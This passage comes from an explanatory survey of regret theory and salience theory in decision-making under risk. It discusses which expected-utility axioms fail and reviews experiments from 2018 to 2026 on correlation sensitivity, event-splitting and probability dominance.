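Adding transitivity leads back to expected utility. In this framework, transitivity requires that if L is at least as good as M under some joint distribution, and M is at least as good as N under some joint distribution, then L is at least as good as N under every joint distribution. When N is M itself, the second premise holds, because every lottery is as good as an identical copy that always pays the same. So if L is at least as good as M under one joint distribution, it must be at least as good under every other. Correlation then no longer matters, and the rotation proof reduces ψ to a difference in utilities.

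### Which axiom fails

Herweg and Müller write that regret theory relaxes transitivity and not independence. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan found a version of the theory in which independence is the only axiom that fails. Both can be right, because the answer depends on how one describes the options:

| Options described as | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries over money, drawn separately | Fails for some ψ | Fails |
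| Joint distributions of money payoffs | Fails | Holds, in its strong form |
| Lotteries over enriched outcomes | Can hold | Can hold |

The table covers every ψ that is not a difference in utilities. In the first row, regret preferences generally violate both axioms, but the weighted utility form of ψ keeps transitivity. Independence cannot hold without transitivity. If it held and L ≻ M ≻ N ≻ L, some mixture T of L and N would be as good as M. By the mixture formula for SSB utility, ψ(T, L) would then equal ψ(M, L), which is negative. But ψ(T, L) is also a positive fraction of ψ(N, L), which is positive. Independence would therefore rule out cycles, and the two axioms together would give expected utility.

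The second row is the basis for Lanzani's conclusion that transitivity is the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom to relax. The conclusion depends on counting strong independence as the counterpart of the original independence axiom. Ordinary independence combines strong independence with the assumption that joint distributions do not matter, and regret theory keeps only the first part. Strong independence is enough for someone who accepts ordinary independence because a shared payoff should cancel, but not for someone who accepts it because a lottery's value should not depend on the alternative.

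The drawback of the third description, as before, is that choices between two options can no longer violate transitivity. An advantage of the second is that both axioms can be tested with money payoffs. A cycle of choices would violate transitivity, and a choice that changes when a shared payoff changes would violate strong independence.

### When a shared payoff matters

Anyone who makes the Allais choices when a single draw determines the outcomes of both options violates strong independence. Neither regret theory nor salience theory can explain these choices, for any ψ or δ. Few people in Bordalo and colleagues' experiment switched, and those who did showed no clear pattern. Chew and Zhang nevertheless build a theory that allows such switches.

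Correlation betweenness is a weaker axiom that replaces independence over joint distributions. For ordinary lotteries, betweenness compares a mixture only with the two lotteries that form it. It does not restrict preferences when both lotteries are mixed with a third, which is the step the Allais problem relies on.

Weighted utility, Chew's earlier theory, is the simplest example of what this permits. Let v(x) = x, give the payoff of zero a weight of 2, and give all other payoffs a weight of 1. When z is 2,400, the riskier option is worth

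(0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 2) ≈ 2,385,

so the person takes the sure 2,400. When z is zero, the riskier option is worth 825/1.67 ≈ 494 and the safer one 816/1.66 ≈ 492, so she switches. Since each lottery has a value of its own, she makes these choices whether there is one draw or two. Her preferences are transitive and not correlation-sensitive, but they violate even strong independence.

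According to HKUST's seminar summary of *Axiomatizing Correlation Preference*, preferences that satisfy independence over joint distributions and are not correlation-sensitive reduce to expected utility, which is transitive. Under strong independence, then, preferences are correlation-sensitive exactly when they are intransitive. Under betweenness, preferences can be intransitive without being correlation-sensitive. Betweenness and projective independence, without correlation sensitivity, lead to SSB utility, which allows cycles. Adding transitivity gives weighted utility.

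Chew and Zhang also describe a wider class of preferences that includes two ways of weakening Savage's theory. Fishburn's 1989 theory keeps the sure-thing principle and gives up transitivity, while Mark Machina and David Schmeidler's 1992 theory does the reverse. If people make the Allais choices with shared states, that is evidence against Fishburn's theory, and repeated cycles are evidence against Machina and Schmeidler's.

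## Tests of correlation sensitivity, 2018 to 2026

Salience theory revived an old test of regret theory, in which researchers keep two lotteries the same, change only their joint distribution and see whether people switch between them. Between 2018 and 2022, three research groups reported the switches that salience theory predicts. But changing the joint distribution in their experiments also changed how many times some payoffs appeared on the screen. Starmer and Sugden had found the same flaw in the experiments of the 1980s.

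### The evidence for salience theory

Two of the groups used the Allais problem. Frydman and Mormann (2018) presented it with a separate draw for each option, with one draw for both, and with a joint distribution in between. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2022) used a wider range of payoffs and probabilities. An early version of their *Risk and Rationality* describes 283 subjects. Like Bordalo and colleagues, both groups found the Allais pattern more often with separate draws than with a single draw.

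Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2020) used pairs of lotteries that have the same expected payoff and variance but opposite skewness. The less likely payoff is the high one in the right-skewed lottery and the low one in the left-skewed lottery. In one of their pairs, both lotteries have an expected payoff of 108. The first arrangement matches each lottery's high payoff with the other's low one:

| Option | 36% | 64% |
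|---|---|---|
| Left-skewed | 60 | 135 |
| Right-skewed | 156 | 81 |

The second arrangement matches high payoffs with high ones as far as possible:

| Option | 36% | 28% | 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-skewed | 60 | 135 | 135 |
| Right-skewed | 81 | 81 | 156 |

The largest difference is 96 in the first table, where it favours the right-skewed option, and 54 in the second, where it favours the left-skewed one. Salience theory and regret theory with regret aversion therefore both predict that the right-skewed option is more popular in the first arrangement than in the second.

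Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster tested 192 people. For three pairs of this kind, the share choosing the right-skewed option was 12.7 percentage points higher in the first arrangement. For three other, more lopsided pairs, in which the largest difference favours the right-skewed option in both arrangements, the share was only about 1 point higher. Both results fit the theory.

However, event-splitting would produce the same shift. The second table shows the left-skewed option's high payoff twice and the right-skewed option's low payoff twice, which makes the left-skewed option look better.

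*Salience or event splitting* explains that the Allais experiments had a similar problem. When the common payoff is zero, a table for one draw needs three columns and a table for separate draws needs four. The extra column repeats the riskier option's high payoff and the safer option's zero, which makes people more likely to choose the riskier option, as salience theory also predicts. Bruhin and colleagues sometimes described separate draws without a table, but their tables for one draw then repeated the safer option's high payoff, which again pushed choices in the direction the theory predicts.

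### Keeping the columns the same

Loewenfeld and Zheng ran both kinds of test in Beijing with 296 students. One group of 149 saw tables whose columns changed with the joint distribution, as in the earlier studies. The other 147 always saw the same columns. For the Allais problem, this takes five columns. With Bordalo and colleagues' payoffs, rescaled, and a common payoff of zero, the options look roughly like this:

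| Option | 11% | 22% | 44% | 22% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier | 125 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer, one draw | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Safer, separate draws | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

As in the original Allais problem, separate draws should make the Allais pattern more common among people who are regret averse. The next table gives the change in its frequency, in percentage points, after subtracting people who showed the reverse pattern:

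| Riskier option's payoffs | Safer option's high payoff | Columns change | Columns stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or 0 | 120 | +46 | +11 |
| 95 or 5 | 76 | +24 | −1 |
| 145 or 22 | 104 | +28 | −14 |
| All three | | +33 | −1 |

The effect was large for every set of payoffs when the columns changed, but averaged about zero when they stayed the same. Even with the columns fixed, the first and third sets produced significant effects, in opposite directions. An experiment that used only Bordalo and colleagues' payoffs would have supported salience theory without any change in the columns.

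The skewed pairs gave a more confusing result. When the columns changed, 42 percent chose the right-skewed option in the more symmetric pairs in the first arrangement and 56 percent in the second, whereas Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster had found a higher share in the first. With the columns fixed, the shares were 51 and 53 percent, not a significant difference.

Two other experiments did reproduce the original shift when the columns changed. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster ran one in 2021, after corresponding with Loewenfeld and Zheng, and found no consistent effect when the columns were held fixed. Christoph Ostermair ran the other independently and found, with the columns held fixed, a significant effect opposite to the one salience theory predicts.

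Ostermair (2021), in *Investigating the empirical validity of salience theory while controlling for display format*, planned two experiments with 130 people each. The first added six choices to Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's twelve. These kept the first arrangement but split its columns as in the second arrangement, so any change in choices would have to come from splitting. He also presented Frydman and Mormann's lotteries as separate draws, on two pie charts with the original splits. If the original pattern still appeared, the joint distribution could not have caused it.

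In his second experiment, every choice had three equally likely states, so he could rearrange the payoffs without changing the columns. He also included versions in which splitting worked against the prediction of salience theory. Ostermair (2022) used Allais problems with subjective probabilities and also found event-splitting effects. Loewenfeld (2024) interprets the results in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* as moderate evidence for the opposite of regret aversion.

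With fixed columns, none of the three experiments on skewed pairs found the predicted effect. This does not prove that people ignore the joint distribution, because they may have strong preferences between the lotteries. In the more lopsided pairs, about nine in ten of Loewenfeld and Zheng's students chose the right-skewed option in either arrangement, which left little room for the joint distribution to affect their choices.

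### One choice between identical lotteries

Loewenfeld and Zheng (2026), in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk*, avoided this problem by offering a choice between two copies of the same lottery. They used the rotated payoffs from the theory of preference cycles. One of their questions had these payoffs in three equally likely states:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
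|---|---|---|---|
| X | 101 | 53 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 101 | 53 |

A regret-averse person chooses X, which pays 101 more than Y in state 1. Someone who gives more weight to the two smaller differences, 48 and 53, taken together chooses Y. Loewenfeld and Zheng call this "decreasing sensitivity to payoff differences". Someone who values each lottery independently of the other is indifferent and should choose X about half the time.

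Each payoff appears once in each option, so there is no event-splitting, and probability weighting cannot make one copy of a lottery better than the other. Using a single choice also avoids the errors that accumulated in earlier tests.

Loewenfeld and Zheng match each of the three answers to a type of person, but a choice shows a person's type only for the payoffs in that question, because ψ could give extra weight to large differences for some payoffs and to small ones for others. They therefore used several sets of payoffs, some with four or six states. In one six-state question, X paid 90 more in one state and 18 less in each of the other five.

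An earlier version of the article, in Loewenfeld's thesis, reports three experiments in China with 901 people. The table gives the results for those who saw an ordinary state table:

| Experiment | People | Share of choices for X |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, March 2021 (students) | 289 | 48.1% |
| Online, June 2022 | 145 | 45.1% |
| Online, December 2022 | 158 | 39.0% |

Regret aversion predicts more than 50 percent. The laboratory result does not differ significantly from 50 percent at the 0.05 level, but both online results are significantly below it. The preference for Y seemed to be stronger with six states. Loewenfeld and Zheng randomised the order of the columns, so column position cannot explain it.

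They had excluded another 191 people for choosing an option that was plainly worse, 173 of them in the last experiment. Including these people shrinks the effects but does not change their direction.

Smaller samples gave similar results. A group of 52 students at another Chinese university preferred X in only 26 percent of their choices, and a group of 40 students in Beijing did so in 39 percent. The first group also preferred Y when the payoffs were losses.

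### Paying for the preferred arrangement

People who are otherwise indifferent may choose Y for a trivial reason. The last experiment therefore also tested whether they would give up some payoff for this preference, using questions in which one option paid an extra 1, 3 or 9 units in every state. These bonuses were about 2, 6 and 18 percent of the expected payoff and made the option stochastically dominant.

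With the ordinary state table, people chose the dominated option 27.1 percent of the time when it was Y, but only 15.2 percent of the time when it was X. Quiggin had proved that regret theory requires violations of stochastic dominance. Some people violated dominance because of how the payoffs lined up, but mostly in the opposite direction from what regret aversion predicts.

Regret aversion as strong as earlier researchers measured should have been easy to detect. Suppose choiceless utility is linear and Q(d) = d¹·⁶⁷, with the exponent that Baillon and colleagues estimated from their pooled data. When the payoffs are 101, 53 and 0, a person with these preferences chooses X even if 9 is added to each of Y's payoffs, because 92¹·⁶⁷ (about 1,903) is greater than 57¹·⁶⁷ + 62¹·⁶⁷ (about 1,840).

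Decreasing sensitivity also undermines regret theory's explanations of other behaviour. It makes the surplus ψ(h, l) − ψ(h, m) − ψ(m, l) negative, so separate draws push a person away from the Allais pattern instead of towards it. With linear choiceless utility, she turns down both a fair lottery ticket with a small chance of a large prize and fair insurance against a rare loss. If she cycles among D, P and S, she cycles in the direction that was rare in the 1991 experiment.

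### The missing regret-averse group

Averages could hide a regret-averse group whose choices others cancel out. Loewenfeld and Zheng therefore applied latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of choice. They used the 467 people in the last experiment, each of whom had answered nine questions of each kind. A model with four groups fitted best:

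| Group | Share of people | Chose X, no bonus | Chose X, bonus on X | Chose X, bonus on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not correlation-sensitive | 49% | 48% | 99% | 2% |
| Strong decreasing sensitivity | 17% | 23% | 33% | 23% |
| Weak decreasing sensitivity | 21% | 41% | 77% | 8% |
| Apparently random | 13% | 51% | 54% | 45% |

The first group almost always took the bonus, wherever it was. The second usually chose Y, even when that meant giving up the bonus. None of these groups was regret averse. When Loewenfeld and Zheng allowed seven groups, a moderately regret-averse one appeared, but it contained only 1.4 percent of the people.

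Loewenfeld and Zheng conclude in their published abstract that a minority accounts for the overall pattern and that most people show no correlation sensitivity. That conclusion depends on combining results from three ways of displaying the options. Among people who saw an ordinary state table, only 34 percent showed no correlation sensitivity, while 19 percent showed strong and 32 percent weak decreasing sensitivity. About half of them therefore leaned towards Y, though many only slightly.

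### Comparing states or comparing columns

In an ordinary state table, each column is a state, so a person who prefers Y may be comparing what the options pay in the same state or simply comparing the numbers that appear one above the other. To separate these explanations, Loewenfeld and Zheng used a wheel of fortune with coloured fields and wrote the winning colour next to each payoff. The table shows how their three displays work, with the colours chosen for illustration:

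| Display | Option | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | X | 101 on red | 53 on blue | 0 on green |
| | Y | 0 on red | 101 on blue | 53 on green |
| Columns only | X | 101 on red | 53 on blue | 0 on green |
| | Y | 0 on green | 101 on red | 53 on blue |
| States only | X | 101 on red | 53 on blue | 0 on green |
| | Y | 101 on blue | 53 on green | 0 on red |

In the columns-only display, both options pay the same on every colour, so neither choice can lead to regret. Any preference for Y must come from comparing the numbers in each column. In the states-only display, the numbers in each column are equal, and a person has to look across columns to find what the other option pays on the same colour.

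| Display | People | Share of choices for X | Strong decreasing sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 158 | 39.0% | 19% |
| Columns only | 159 | 46.1% | 9% |
| States only | 150 | 43.3% | 22% |

X's share was significantly below 50 percent in all three displays. The shortfall was 3.9 points with columns only, 6.7 points with states only, and 11 points with the ordinary table, where both comparisons favour Y. The first two shortfalls add up to nearly the third. Comparing states may matter somewhat more than comparing columns, but the difference between 3.9 and 6.7 points is not significant. The strong group was about as large with states only as with the ordinary table. Its members seem to care about what the options pay in the same state, since they made the effort to find out.

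Loewenfeld and Zheng also tested whether immediate feedback affected choices. In the first two experiments, people learned the result of some choices straight away. In the laboratory, they chose X 47.8 percent of the time with immediate feedback and 48.4 percent without it. Online, the figures were 44.8 and 45.4 percent. These differences are not significant, but the test does not rule out regret, because everyone eventually learned the result of any choice that counted for payment. Since each of an option's payoffs occurred in only one state, that result also revealed what the other option would have paid.

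### A more favourable result for both theories

Songyu He tested axioms for regret theory and salience theory in an online experiment with 800 people and found support for both theories on average. The original plan was to test about 200 people in a university laboratory, but too few people took part on campus during the summer (He, 2023, *Statement of Design Change*).

The first part of the experiment kept the probabilities fixed and varied the payoffs to test the swapping axiom behind the 1982 form of regret theory. The second part kept the payoffs fixed and varied the probabilities to test whether one large difference counts for more than the smaller differences that add up to it, as salience theory requires.

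The result for regret theory is compatible with Loewenfeld and Zheng's. The swapping axiom holds for any increasing Q, whether convex, concave or linear, so support for the axiom is not evidence of regret aversion.

The results for salience theory are harder to reconcile, because the theory's ordering property implies regret aversion. Probability weighting may be part of the explanation. It can look like regret aversion when an experimenter varies the probabilities, as in Bleichrodt and colleagues' measurements, but it cannot create a preference between X and Y.

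The averages in He's results also conceal large differences between people. Violation rates for the main hypotheses ranged from 39 to 72 percent. People who answered at random would violate a hypothesis that one quantity is larger than another about half the time. An average can therefore support a theory even if the theory describes only a minority of people, or if the support comes from a few people with extreme answers.

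### Choosing the option that usually pays more

Some people may choose Y by a simpler rule, called probability dominance, of taking whichever option is more likely to pay more than the other. Y pays more in two of the three states, or five of the six, so this rule could explain why the preference for Y was stronger with more states. It also fits the behaviour of the strong group. In all but one of the questions, the bonus was too small to change which option paid more in any state, so people who only counted states would have ignored it.

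A concave ψ can explain the same choices, but the two explanations disagree about other joint distributions. Take two copies of another lottery, with five equally likely states:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 50 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 |

Someone who counts states chooses the second option, which pays more in three of the five. Someone with linear choiceless utility and Q(d) = √d chooses the first, because its regret value is

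⅕(√50 + √50 − √1 − √1 − √98) ≈ 0.45.

Regret itself could also lead people to choose Y. Suppose a person never feels rejoicing, and feels the same regret, r, whenever the other option would have paid more, however small the difference. Then Q(d) = d + r for every positive d. With three states and linear choiceless utility, she chooses Y over X unless X has a bonus of more than r/3 in every state. Loewenfeld and Zheng's results therefore count against regret that grows faster than the shortfall, but not against a fixed regret at having chosen the option that paid less.

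In another experiment in Loewenfeld's thesis, people judged decisions in much this way. Students in Toulouse chose between options like X and Y on behalf of someone else, who saw the choice and the result before deciding whether to pay the student a bonus. The people paying bonuses tended to reward a choice if it paid more than the alternative in the state that occurred. Many of them were therefore more likely to reward the stochastically dominated option when it paid more in most states. But when they chose for themselves, they usually took the dominant one.

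Loewenfeld and Zheng designed another experiment to find out whether a concave ψ or probability dominance explains the preference for Y. Their first plan, *Disentangle the mechanisms underlying correlation sensitivity in decision making* (April 2024), was to test 200 students in Beijing, half with three or four states and half with seven or eight. In October they registered a smaller version, *Correlation sensitivity*, with two classroom experiments in which they expected about 40 and 50 people.

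In the smaller version, people choose between the same lotteries under different joint distributions, including some for which the two explanations predict different choices. They also choose between options whose joint distribution is hidden, and can ask to see it first. Seeing it is sometimes free, sometimes costs 2 percent of the expected payoff and sometimes earns them that amount. This tests whether people value knowing the joint distribution or would rather not know it. Loewenfeld and Zheng finished collecting data on 17 October 2024, but the registry lists no results.
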